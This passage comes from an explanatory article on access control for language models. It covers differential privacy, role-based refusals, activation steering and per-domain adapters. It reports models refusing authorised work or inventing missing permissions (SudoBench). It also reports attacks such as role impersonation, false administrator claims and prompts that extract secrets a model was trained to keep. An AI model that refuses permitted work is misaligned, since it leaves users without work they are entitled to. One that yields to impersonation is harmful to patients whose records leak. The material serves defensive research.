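The same must hold with the two databases swapped. With a small ε, any answer is nearly as likely without Mr X's record as with it. With ε = 0, the probabilities are equal, which is noninterference for a single record.

Suppose a hospital keeps a register of patients with schizophrenia. Someone knows every other entry and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Mr X is on it. The value of ε limits how far an answer can raise that estimate:

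| ε | Largest change in an answer's probability | Highest estimate after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 45% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.96% |

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's auditors also limited how far an answer could change a user's estimate, but that limit depended on an assumption about what the user believed beforehand. Differential privacy does not need that assumption, and later calculations with the answers do not weaken its guarantee unless they use the original data again.

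For counts and sums, a system can meet the definition by adding Laplace noise to the answer. This noise is a random amount *x* whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|*x*|/*b*), so small amounts are more likely than large ones. The scale *b* is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the answer. Adding or removing a record moves the centre of the noisy answer's distribution by at most Δ, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/*b*) = e^ε.

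The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × *b*. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4 patients, whether the count is 30 or 30,000.

### Dodd's salary with noise

To release salary totals this way, the university needs a limit on how much one person's salary can add to a total. Suppose it counts any salary above $25,000 as $25,000. It has to choose this cap without looking at the payroll, since a cap equal to the highest salary would reveal that salary. With ε = 1 per question, *b* is $25,000 and the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about $35,000.

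The user again asks for the total salary of all the women and the total for the women who are not computer science professors. The true totals are $90,000 and $75,000. He might receive $112,000 and $61,000 and conclude that Dodd earns $51,000, or receive $70,000 and $98,000 and conclude that she earns minus $28,000. The noise in the two answers is independent, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × $35,355 = $50,000, compared with her true salary of $15,000.

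Honest users get the same noise, and an error of $35,000 in a total of $90,000 makes the figure nearly useless. At a university with 5,000 women and the same average salary, the total would be $90 million, and the same error would be about 0.04 per cent of it.

### How repeated questions spend the budget

If the user asks both questions 100 times and averages the differences, the standard deviation falls from $50,000 to $5,000. After 2,500 repetitions it is $1,000, which gives him a good estimate of Dodd's salary.

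Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the cost of the answers:

ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε(*T*).

One subtraction adds 2 to the total privacy loss, and 100 repetitions add 200, which makes the guarantee worthless. The university therefore limits the total and stops answering when users reach the limit. This refusal reveals nothing about salaries because it depends only on how many questions people have asked. Unlike Denning's, this system does not have to recognise a rephrased question, because it counts every new answer towards the limit.

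Users who may share what they learn need a common budget, just as they need a common log under query auditing. The university can make the budget last longer by adding more noise to each answer. If 100 questions split a total ε of 1 equally, each gets 0.01, and the noise in a salary total has a standard deviation of $3.5 million. That is about 4 per cent of the larger university's $90 million total, which may be acceptable for research.

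More careful accounting lowers the total ε slightly. In an example from *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), 100 answers with ε = 1 each have a total of about 83.5 instead of 100 if the guarantee may fail with a probability of one in a million. When each answer has an ε of 3 or more, the reduction practically disappears.

### Noise during training

The most direct way to apply this to a language model is to add noise while training it. At each step, the training program

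1. picks a random batch of examples,
2. calculates how each example alone would change the model's weights,
3. scales down any change above a fixed size, and
4. adds up the changes, adds random noise and updates the weights.

The size limit serves the same purpose as the salary cap. After training, users can ask any number of questions without using more of the privacy budget, because the answers depend on the training data only through the weights.

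Google used this method for VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 0.00000000011. Adding δ to the right-hand side of the definition allows for rare outcomes that the factor e^ε does not cover. The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words.

As with the payroll, noise does less damage when it is spread over a large group, so each training step used about 518,000 sequences. The model still performed much worse than a similar one trained without noise:

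| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, no noise | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B (2019), no noise | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The team also gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorised passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some.

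Later work has focused on fine-tuning. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) covers how other organisations can tune and deploy such models.

A model trained with noise may also give more false answers. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On AI topics, Wikipedia supported 43 per cent of the claims from VaultGemma, which was trained with noise, and 52 per cent of those from Gemma 3, which was not. They also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on articles that were new to it. Fine-tuning without noise raised its score from 33 to 38 per cent, but fine-tuning with noise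 (ε = 8) left it at 32 per cent.

Besides leaving gaps in what the model learns, noise can make it spread its probabilities over more words, including wrong ones. A clinic assistant that has not learned whether Mr X takes lithium might still say he doesn't, which could be as dangerous as a deliberate lie.

### Noise at prediction time

An organisation can add noise when the model answers instead of during training, which researchers call private prediction. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. The organisation divides its data into separate parts and trains a model on each. The models vote on every answer, and the system adds noise to the vote counts before it picks the winner. Each record can influence only one model, and so only one vote.

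Retrieval systems can apply differential privacy with a single model. They split the retrieved documents into groups, run the model once with each group, and choose the next token by a vote across the runs. But every token that the documents influence uses up some of the privacy budget, and *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this use adds up rapidly. The repeated runs also require more computation. *InvisibleInk* (2025) reports that earlier methods needed at least 100 times the computation of ordinary generation to produce usable text.

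Several methods use less of the privacy budget. DPSparseVoteRAG uses it only for tokens where the model's output with the documents differs from what it would have written without them. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, 2026) has the model draft an answer from each document. It then adds noise, releases only the most frequent keywords, and has the model write the final answer from those.

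Even so, the privacy loss adds up over many questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, found that applying DPSparseVoteRAG to each question separately could require a total ε of 1,000 to give reasonable answers. Their system, MURAG, gives each document a separate privacy budget, draws on it only when a question uses that document, and stops using the document when the budget runs out. It can answer hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10.

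In the experiments that Zhang lists, however, each document had enough privacy budget for only one question. If several researchers ask about the same rare disease, the first question may use up the budget for the files of the few patients who have it, so later answers can't draw on those files.

A further method, DP-SynRAG, uses noise to write an artificial copy of the whole collection. Users can then ask as many questions as they like, but any detail missing from the copy is missing for good. Zhang's survey shows how differently these systems use the same symbol:

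| System | Protected unit | ε | δ | What the budget covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 0.00000000011 | The finished model |
| DPSparseVoteRAG | One document | 2–40 | 0.0001 | One answer |
| Tang's keywords | One document | 1–8 | 0.0001 | One answer |
| MURAG | One document | 10 | 0 | All answers |
| DP-SynRAG | One document | 10 | 0.001 | The artificial collection |

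DPSparseVoteRAG usually needs an ε of at least 10 per answer to do better than a model with no documents, while Tang's method needs about 2. As the register example shows, an ε of 10 could in principle turn a 10 per cent suspicion into near certainty. Actual attacks may be much less successful. Wu and colleagues report that, with an ε of 10, their systems resisted a leading attack for detecting whether a document is in the collection. But Chadha and colleagues found much more leakage when the attacker could choose the questions, as a clerk can.

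The larger values of δ are also a concern. A system that released each of 10,000 documents word for word with probability 0.001 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.001, and would release about ten documents on average. None of these systems is designed to do that, but the guarantee would not rule it out.

The system also cannot show its sources. Zhang explains that if an assistant displays the documents it used, they have no meaningful privacy guarantee, however much noise was added to the answer. But doctors would need to see those documents to check an answer against the chart.

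### One record or one secret

Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, but an access level usually protects a fact, which may appear in many records. According to the announcement *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but it can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain relevant information.

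Differential privacy suits medical research, where the aim is to learn what is true of many patients without exposing any one of them. It is much less useful to a company trying to keep a project secret. If 3,000 emails mention Project Heron, the model may learn about it because so many people wrote about it.

The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups of records. If a fact appears in *m* records, ε becomes *m*ε, and δ becomes

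δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((*m*−1)ε)).

For VaultGemma, this gives:

| Sequences containing the fact | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 13 | 26 | 3.4 |

Since no probability can exceed 1, a guarantee with a δ of 3.4 rules nothing out. Even a single document can count as seven, because Google's training data included some documents up to seven times and the guarantee counts each copy separately. For retrieval systems, Zhang gives the example of a patient with 20 records. An ε of 10 per document becomes 200 for the patient, and with DPSparseVoteRAG's δ of 0.0001, the guarantee already rules nothing out for two documents.

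These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes over the data. With an ε of 30, the model learned only facts that appeared 60 times in each pass, and with an ε of 13 or less it learned none. A secret in 13 documents may therefore be safe in practice, but the company has no guarantee of that.

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the unit protected by differential privacy can be smaller than a record, such as a diagnosis. The unit can also be larger, and the company could get a guarantee by protecting a larger one. A hospital, for example, can treat all of a patient's records as one unit if it knows which records belong to whom. But nobody has a complete list of the documents that point to Project Heron, so the company would have to protect the whole security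 domain as one unit. With a small ε, the model would then learn almost nothing from that domain, and the company might as well leave it out of training.

Even when the unit is right, noise added during training affects every user. The noise is meant to hide what any one patient's chart contains, which the doctor needs to know. If it prevents the clerk from using the model to find out whether Mr X takes lithium, it also prevents the doctor from doing so.

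Differential privacy also allows inferences that do not depend on any one person's record. Suppose the hospital publishes a noisy but accurate statistic showing that most patients on lithium have bipolar disorder. A clerk who sees Mr X's lithium charges can infer his diagnosis, and could have done so even if the hospital had left his record out of the statistic.

### The objection that access control is absolute

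Jayaraman and colleagues consider probabilistic solutions such as differential privacy unsatisfactory for access control because, in their view, a system either achieves access control or does not. Their Permissioned LLMs instead use separate weights for separate domains.

One reply is that other security measures also rely on probability. An attacker could guess a 128-bit encryption key at the first attempt, but the chance is less than one in 10³⁸, and nobody rejects encryption because of it. By that standard, a probabilistic guarantee is acceptable if the probability of failure is small enough. VaultGemma's δ is small, but its ε of 2 could still let a suspicion rise from 10 to 45 per cent. The reply therefore answers the objection in principle but does little to defend the values of ε in use today.

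Access control and differential privacy solve different problems. Access control can keep the hospital's researcher away from the charts, but it doesn't determine how accurately the hospital should answer his requests for counts. The reconstruction theorem shows that no system can answer very many such requests accurately and still protect the patients. An organisation that releases statistics based on restricted records has to accept some risk, but it can use differential privacy to measure and limit that risk.

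The objection still holds for the restricted records themselves, because the clerk has no right to even a noisy version of Mr X's psychiatric notes. In principle, the clinic could add noise at prediction time for the clerk but not for the doctor. *DP-Fusion* (2025), for example, describes a method that limits how much marked passages in the model's input can influence its answer. But the right setting for the clerk would be ε = 0, which hides the marked passages completely. The clinic can do that more simply by leaving those passages out of the model's input when the clerk is asking.

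## Models told or trained to refuse by role

The clinic can leave restricted passages out of the model's input only if it knows in advance which passages each user may see. The clinic could instead give the model everything, tell it who is asking and what that person may know, and let it decide what to answer. For example, it could tell the model that the user is a billing clerk, and that clerks may see charges and appointments but not clinical notes.

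Instructing a model to refuse by role is easy, and the model can apply rules that would be hard to write as a filter, such as "nothing about a patient's mental health". But Jayaraman and colleagues warn that such instructions stop only some leaks, because a cleverly worded request can override them. Researchers have mostly measured how often models make the wrong decision by having them write database queries, since a program can then work out which requests the model should have refused.

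### Rules in the prompt

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and defined four roles for each database. The first could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns of each table, and the fourth little more than a few harmless tables. A program then marked each question as permitted or forbidden for each role, which gave 19,600 queries for Spider and 35,800 for BIRD.

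In the simplest design, one model receives the question, the layout of the database and the user's permissions, and either writes a query or refuses. In another, the first model writes a query without seeing the permissions, and a second model, the verifier, checks the query against them. Klisura and colleagues report three scores for refusals:

- **Precision** is the share of refusals that were correct.
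- **Recall** is the share of forbidden questions that the system refused. The rest are false permits, which are answers given to users who should have been refused.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

These are the results without worked examples in the prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier:

| Model writing the query | Data | One model: precision | Recall | F1 | With verifier: precision | Recall | F1 |
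|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Spider | .912 | .708 | .797 | .893 | .862 | .877 |
| GPT-4o-mini | BIRD | .649 | .762 | .701 | .775 | .947 | .852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | Spider | .759 | .919 | .832 | .898 | .868 | .883 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | BIRD | .636 | .936 | .757 | .773 | .948 | .851 |
| Mistral-7B | Spider | .642 | .561 | .599 | .909 | .842 | .874 |
| Mistral-7B | BIRD | .502 | .613 | .552 | .769 | .869 | .816 |

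Without the verifier, GPT-4o-mini answered 29 per cent of the forbidden Spider questions and 24 per cent of the forbidden BIRD questions. The verifier reduced this to 14 and 5 per cent. Every F1 score in the table improved, but a higher F1 does not always mean fewer leaks. For DeepSeek-R1 on Spider, F1 rose because fewer of the refusals were wrong, even though the rate of false permits also rose, from 8 to 13 per cent.

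The results also depend on the choice of verifier. When Llama 3.1 checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, it caught 94 per cent of the forbidden ones, but nearly half of the queries it refused should have been allowed.

Mistral-7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway. In large databases, models mistakenly replaced a column's real name with an invented one, such as "user_revenue" for "customer_income". The invented name didn't match the rule about the real column, so the system permitted the query.

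Longer policies made every design less reliable. On BIRD, Klisura and colleagues compared short policies, averaging 2,700 characters, with long ones averaging 22,700. With GPT-4o-mini as both writer and verifier, F1 fell from .90 to .69, and precision fell from .86 to .53. The increase in leakage is less clear. For long policies, they report a recall of .974, which would mean that about 3 per cent of forbidden questions got through, but also a leakage rate of 33 per cent.

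Rules that allow partial answers are harder still for models to follow. Each test case in OrgAccess, which Sanyal and colleagues published in 2025, gives an employee's permissions and a request, and the model must decide whether the employee should get a full answer, a partial answer or none. When Klisura and colleagues gave these cases to GPT-4o-mini, its average F1 across the three categories was .29 on the easy cases and .20 on the hard ones. On the hard cases, it correctly identified none of the requests that deserved a full answer. Adding a verifier raised the averages to .38 and .25. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) also lists FraudBench, a test for banking.

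### Results for newer models

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and later models make fewer of these mistakes. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, used Spider, BIRD and a harder collection, LiveSQLBench, with five to nine roles per database. They counted a violation if a model wrote a query for a forbidden request, or if its query for a permitted request used something outside the user's permissions. The rates are shares of all requests:

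| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |

About 47 per cent of the requests in Spider, 65 per cent in BIRD and 76 per cent in LiveSQLBench were forbidden. If all of GPT-5's violations came from forbidden requests, it mishandled about 6, 16 and 23 per cent of them, respectively.

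Many violations would not have leaked anything directly, though. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations in each run of 1,534 questions. In about 126 of them, it should have refused but wrote a query that used only permitted columns, so the user would probably have received a wrong answer instead of a restricted one. In about 69, or 4.5 per cent of all requests, it tried to read a real column that the user was not allowed to see. (A database that enforces its own permissions would have blocked these.)

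Hiding the forbidden columns from GPT-5-mini raised its violation rate from 12.7 to 26.8 per cent, partly because the model guessed their names.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models that could send emails, edit files and post messages. It used 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the model should carry it out in one and refuse in the other. They differ only in one piece of information from the surrounding system, such as the list of things the user may do or whether a memo's author is a verified colleague.

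Without this information, the models refused only 40 per cent of the unauthorised requests. With it, they refused 86 per cent, but they completed just 63 per cent of the authorised ones. Some were much stricter than others:

| Model | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo v2.5 Pro, GLM 5.1 | 98–100% | 33–61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Over 90% | Over 70% |
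| Grok 4.20 | 32% | 79% |

Siu and colleagues examined failures on authorised requests. In 22 per cent of them, the model refused because the material was sensitive ("this is HR data"), although the user was allowed to use it. In another 12 per cent, it claimed that the user lacked a permission, although the system had not reported this. The experiment made the models look somewhat worse than they were because some ran out of turns before they finished, and leaving those cases out raises the completion rate from 63 to 67 per cent. Similar problems appeared in a second set of scenarios, which took place in a hospital.

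### Training a model on roles

An organisation can also fine-tune a model on examples of each role's permitted and forbidden requests. Klisura and colleagues did this with Spider. On combinations of database and role that it had not seen, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B reached an F1 of .933, better than any of their designs with a verifier. On BIRD, its F1 was only .663, and it answered 19 per cent of the forbidden questions. Llama 3.1's F1 also dropped, from .878 on Spider to .646 on BIRD.

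Fei and colleagues found that such training can teach a model to refuse more often without teaching it to apply permissions. Before fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model built for database queries refused almost no forbidden requests. Afterwards it refused 91 per cent of them on Spider and 79 per cent on BIRD. But the share of permitted requests that it answered correctly fell from 61 to 45 per cent on Spider, and from 38 to 17 per cent on BIRD.

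In both experiments, the prompt still stated the permissions. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) gave the model only the user's role, so it had to learn from examples what each role may ask. They invented organisations with 20 roles, such as a chief executive with four department managers and their teams. They grouped an existing collection of instructions by similarity and assigned the groups to roles.

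Models trained to answer or refuse directly granted 24 to 34 per cent of the forbidden requests and denied 17 to 23 per cent of the permitted ones. Models trained only to decide whether to grant access did somewhat better, but still granted 20 to 31 per cent of the forbidden requests. The boundaries between roles were generated by computer, and some were probably arbitrary, so a model might do better with real job descriptions. A clinic that relied on this method would have to retrain its model whenever a clerk took on new duties.

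### Steering the model's activations

Two methods from 2026 act on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Both rely on the finding that the same question produces measurably different activations when the prompt gives the user different permissions.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, present a method called AAAC. It runs sample questions for each role and averages the activations, which gives one "anchor" per role. When a user asks something, the system measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's role. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are far away, it refuses. In between, the system changes the activations *h* to

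*h* + α(*c* − *h*) − β[(*c*₁ − *h*) + (*c*₂ − *h*) + …],

where *c* is the anchor for the user's role and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the anchors for permissions the user lacks. The first term pulls the activations towards what the user may see, and the second pushes them away from the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters and 11,000 questions about five departments of a company. When users pretended to have another role, they got past written rules in 28 to 31 per cent of attempts and past AAAC in 8 to 10 per cent. In ordinary use, AAAC's violation score was below 1 per cent. But that score counts words restricted to other departments, so it could miss restricted information expressed in other words.

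Several of the same researchers then developed PERMIT (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They found that permissions change the activations mainly in a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80 per cent of the change. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions and an adjustment for each permission level, and leaves the rest of the model as it is.

The test used medical records with four roles and four permission levels. With written rules alone, Llama 3.1 8B disclosed restricted information in 9.0 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 42.2 per cent. With PERMIT, the rates fell to 0.0 and 2.5 per cent, and Llama's answers contained almost as much permitted information as they did with written rules alone. When users claimed to be administrators, Llama's disclosure rate was 14.0 per cent with written rules and 1.0 per cent with PERMIT. Sun and colleagues do not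 claim a formal guarantee and say that attackers who adapt to the method may do better. They recommend adding PERMIT to existing access controls rather than replacing them.

### What an error rate means over many attempts

A false-permit rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but a user can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one leak in *n* attempts is

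1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Lower rates mostly buy more time:

| False-permit rate | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Forbidden requests can come from mistakes as well as attacks. If the clinic's staff make 20 by mistake each day, that is 7,300 a year. To keep the chance of a leak in a year to 1 per cent, the model could wrongly answer only about one forbidden request in 730,000.

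Real attempts are not fully independent, which can lower or raise the risk. If the model always gives the same answer to the same words, repeating a question a hundred times is no better than asking once. Failures may also cluster. Suppose the model always reveals the diagnoses of 1 per cent of patients and never those of the others. Its average false-permit rate is 1 per cent, but a clerk who asks about Mr X a hundred times has only a 1 per cent chance of success. If she asks about a hundred different patients, she has roughly a 63 per cent chance of learning at least one diagnosis.

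The formula is too optimistic when a user learns from each refusal. The tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first, and an average over a fixed list of test questions does not measure the difference. Even if the attempts are not independent, the chance of a leak is at most *n* × *p*, provided *p* is an upper limit for every attempt, including those the user has improved after earlier refusals.

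### Finding a leak and ruling one out

The clinic therefore needs to know the model's false-permit rate. If a tester makes *n* random attempts and sees no leak, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. A model that refused all 135 unauthorised requests in SudoBench could still fail on about 2 per cent of similar ones. To show that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million attempts without a leak.

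Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much such testing can miss. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to remember invented 16-character secrets and refuse to reveal them. They then ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set on each of 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model. At least one prompt revealed the secret in 30 combinations, and none did in the other 18.

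A tester who tried only 256 of the prompts, chosen at random, would on average have found no leak in 41 per cent of the 30 leaking cases. Most of these misses would have been in cases where seven or fewer prompts revealed the secret. If only one prompt reveals it, 256 attempts have about a 6 per cent chance of finding that prompt, and the tester would need 3,892 attempts for a 95 per cent chance.

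Feng and Stiller distinguish finding a leak from certifying that none exists. Anyone can confirm a leak by running the prompt again, but a certificate has to cover every prompt the user might send, and real users can write far more than 4,096. Feng and Stiller proved that certification is co-NP-complete for models in general, even when their answers involve no randomness. So there is very probably no method that always settles the question quickly, and some safe models very probably have no short proof of safety. When answers are random and the clinic will accept a small probability of a leak, certification is harder still, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the leaking answers to each prompt. Feng and Stiller also found faster methods for some simplified models, but those methods do not cover the models that organisations use.

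Even a complete check applies only to the prompts and set-up the tester used. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, the verdict on one of the 48 combinations changed from safe to unsafe. A separate search with other prompts also recovered the secret in that combination.

### Role-based refusals compared with an auditor

Even a model that applied its policy perfectly would do less than an auditor. An auditor has to consider past answers, what the user already knows, and what follows from both, without letting its decision depend on the secret.

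The experiments on role-based refusal evaluate each request separately. Fei and colleagues do not test whether users can infer restricted information from information they are allowed to see. In their example, a user who may not see salaries can calculate them by multiplying hourly wages by hours worked, both of which the user may see. Zhang and colleagues designed AAAC for single questions and expect it to have trouble when a user combines information from several areas.

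No model can solve this problem if it sees only the question, the user's role and the policy. Once somebody has received one of the two totals that together reveal Dodd's salary, the other is no longer safe to disclose. The model sees the same inputs whether or not the first total has been disclosed, so it must either leak the salary in this case or refuse a harmless question when nobody has received the first total.

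Some of these systems do better on the requirement that a refusal should not depend on the secret. In Klisura and colleagues' designs, the model sees the names of the tables and columns but not the records. It decides whether Dodd's salary is off limits without knowing the amount, so its refusal reveals nothing about it. In PERMIT, the model is given the restricted medical record when it answers, so what it says, or how it refuses, could depend on what the record contains. The same applies to a model that learned the records in training.

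Better models will probably avoid many of the errors in these experiments. They may handle longer policies, stop inventing column names, reject false claims to be an administrator, refuse fewer permitted requests, and get better at working out what an answer implies. But even a more capable model cannot take account of an answer that someone else received last week unless the system shows it that answer. The model's decision then depends on earlier answers as well as the current query, so the clinic has to keep the same records, and make the same assumptions about what users already know, as it would for an auditor.

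### The case for relying on refusals

One can still reasonably argue that very reliable refusals are enough in practice. Clinics already trust receptionists and nurses to decide what they may tell whom, even though people make mistakes too. Organisations also widely use standard database permissions, which don't prevent users from combining permitted facts either. And models are improving quickly. On Spider, GPT-5's violation rate was less than a sixth of GPT-4o-mini's.

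The clinic also knows who its users are, so it can log refusals, lock an account after five of them and discipline anyone who keeps trying. With a false-permit rate of 1 per cent and independent attempts, a user then has about a 5 per cent chance of a leak before the account locks, compared with 63 per cent over a hundred attempts. With a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance before the lock is about 0.5 per cent. Most forbidden requests are probably accidents, and a clerk who asks for the wrong file by mistake is unlikely to keep asking.

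This argument depends on the model refusing the right requests. The four models that refused at least 98 per cent of unauthorised requests in SudoBench also failed to complete 39 to 67 per cent of authorised ones. If many of those failures are refusals, a limit of five refusals would soon lock out honest clerks. The limit also wouldn't stop someone who subtracts one permitted total from another to work out a restricted figure, because neither question triggers a refusal.

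The clinic could accept these weaknesses for appointment times or office gossip. It has much less reason to accept them for psychiatric notes, because one disclosure can do lasting harm and the clerk never needs the model to read the notes. Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should check permissions, because it can block an unauthorised action whatever the model outputs.

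## Separate weights for each access level

Software around a model can't block access to a single fact in weights that every user shares, but it can choose which weights to use for each user. If the clinic keeps everything a model learns from psychiatric notes in weights used only for doctors' questions, a clerk can't get that information however she rephrases her question.

### A complete model for each level

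The simplest design is to train a whole model for each access level, using only data that people at that level may see. The clerks' model has never processed a psychiatric note, so rewriting all of those notes would not change its answers. This is noninterference, at least for the training data, and it does not depend on the model's judgement. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) calls separately trained models a "gold standard" for access control.

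Training a separate model for each access level is expensive, because five sets of permissions need five training runs. Each model also has less data to learn from. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2024) measured the effect by treating ten kinds of recipe as ten access levels, and the reviews of 50 films as 50 more. Compared with training one model on everything, training a separate model for each level raised perplexity from 15.6 to 27.9 for recipes and from 41.6 to 54.2 for reviews. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Each model was tested on new text from its own level, so a model trained on only one kind of recipe did worse even on that kind.

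Need-to-know rules raise the cost of using separate models, since every distinct combination of permissions needs its own model. Zhang and colleagues, whose AAAC method steers one shared model, also object that separate models become harder to maintain as the number of roles grows.

Governments already separate computer networks by classification and now run language models on them. In December 2025, the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. Two months later, Claude was the only model available on the department's classified systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran on unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks (DefenseScoop,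 2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Each network needs its own secure infrastructure. Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided it for Claude under a 2024 deal, according to Fortune (2026).

Separate networks keep apart what users type, the documents a model retrieves and anything a copy of the model learns there. Every network can start with the same weights, because a model trained on public text can run on any of them. But a copy fine-tuned on secret documents has to stay at the secret level or above. Separate networks do little to enforce need-to-know limits among users with the same clearance.

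### Permissioned LLMs

Another design uses fewer resources by sharing most of the weights and separating only what the model learns from restricted data. Jayaraman and colleagues' Permissioned LLMs do this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that a system can switch on or off.

The adapters use a common technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model calculates with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With the width of 64 that Jayaraman and colleagues chose, *B* and *A* together hold about 524,000, or 3 per cent as many.

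The procedure is as follows:

1. In training, each batch of examples comes from one security domain and changes only that domain's adapter.
2. When a user sends a question, the system around the model checks the user's credentials and looks up the permitted domains.
3. The model answers with the adapters for those domains switched on and all others off.

This is straightforward for a clerk who may see only billing records. For a doctor who may see both billing records and clinical notes, Jayaraman and colleagues tried three methods:

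- **Activate** switches on both adapters and averages their effects while the model runs. It needs no further training, but the adapters disrupt each other, and performance collapses beyond two domains.
- **Merge** combines the adapters' weights into one new adapter in advance. It copes better with three or more domains but still loses quality with each one added.
- **Union** trains a new adapter on the pooled data of both domains. It works best and costs most, because *n* domains have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten domains could need 1,023 adapters, not counting the empty combination, though Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer.

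### What the proof establishes

To prove that these methods enforce permissions, Jayaraman and colleagues define a relevant response. Let *S* be the set of domains a user may access, and *W*(*S*) the weights that changed during training on those domains. A response is relevant to *S* if the model generates it using only *W*(*S*) and weights that belong to no domain, such as those of the original public model. The system enforces access control correctly if every response to every user is relevant to that user's domains.

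In the proof, training sends each domain's data only to the adapters meant for it, so no other domain affects them. When a user asks a question, the system switches on only the adapters for the user's domains. The response therefore comes from those adapters and the original weights, which makes it relevant.

The clerk's answers depend only on her question, the original weights and the billing adapter, and the psychiatric notes affect none of these. She therefore can't extract the notes through repeated attempts or clever wording, which role-based refusals could not guarantee. Whether the assistant refuses to answer can't depend on the notes either.

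Jayaraman and colleagues assume in their proof that the surrounding system assigns the right domains to each user and that nobody can tamper with the assignment. They also assume that every training record is labelled correctly and that the original weights contain nothing restricted. Another design, LOCKET, uses a key in the user's prompt to select the adapter. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) warns that this design does not protect against stolen keys, which the organisation has to replace.

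### Testing whether the right adapter is on

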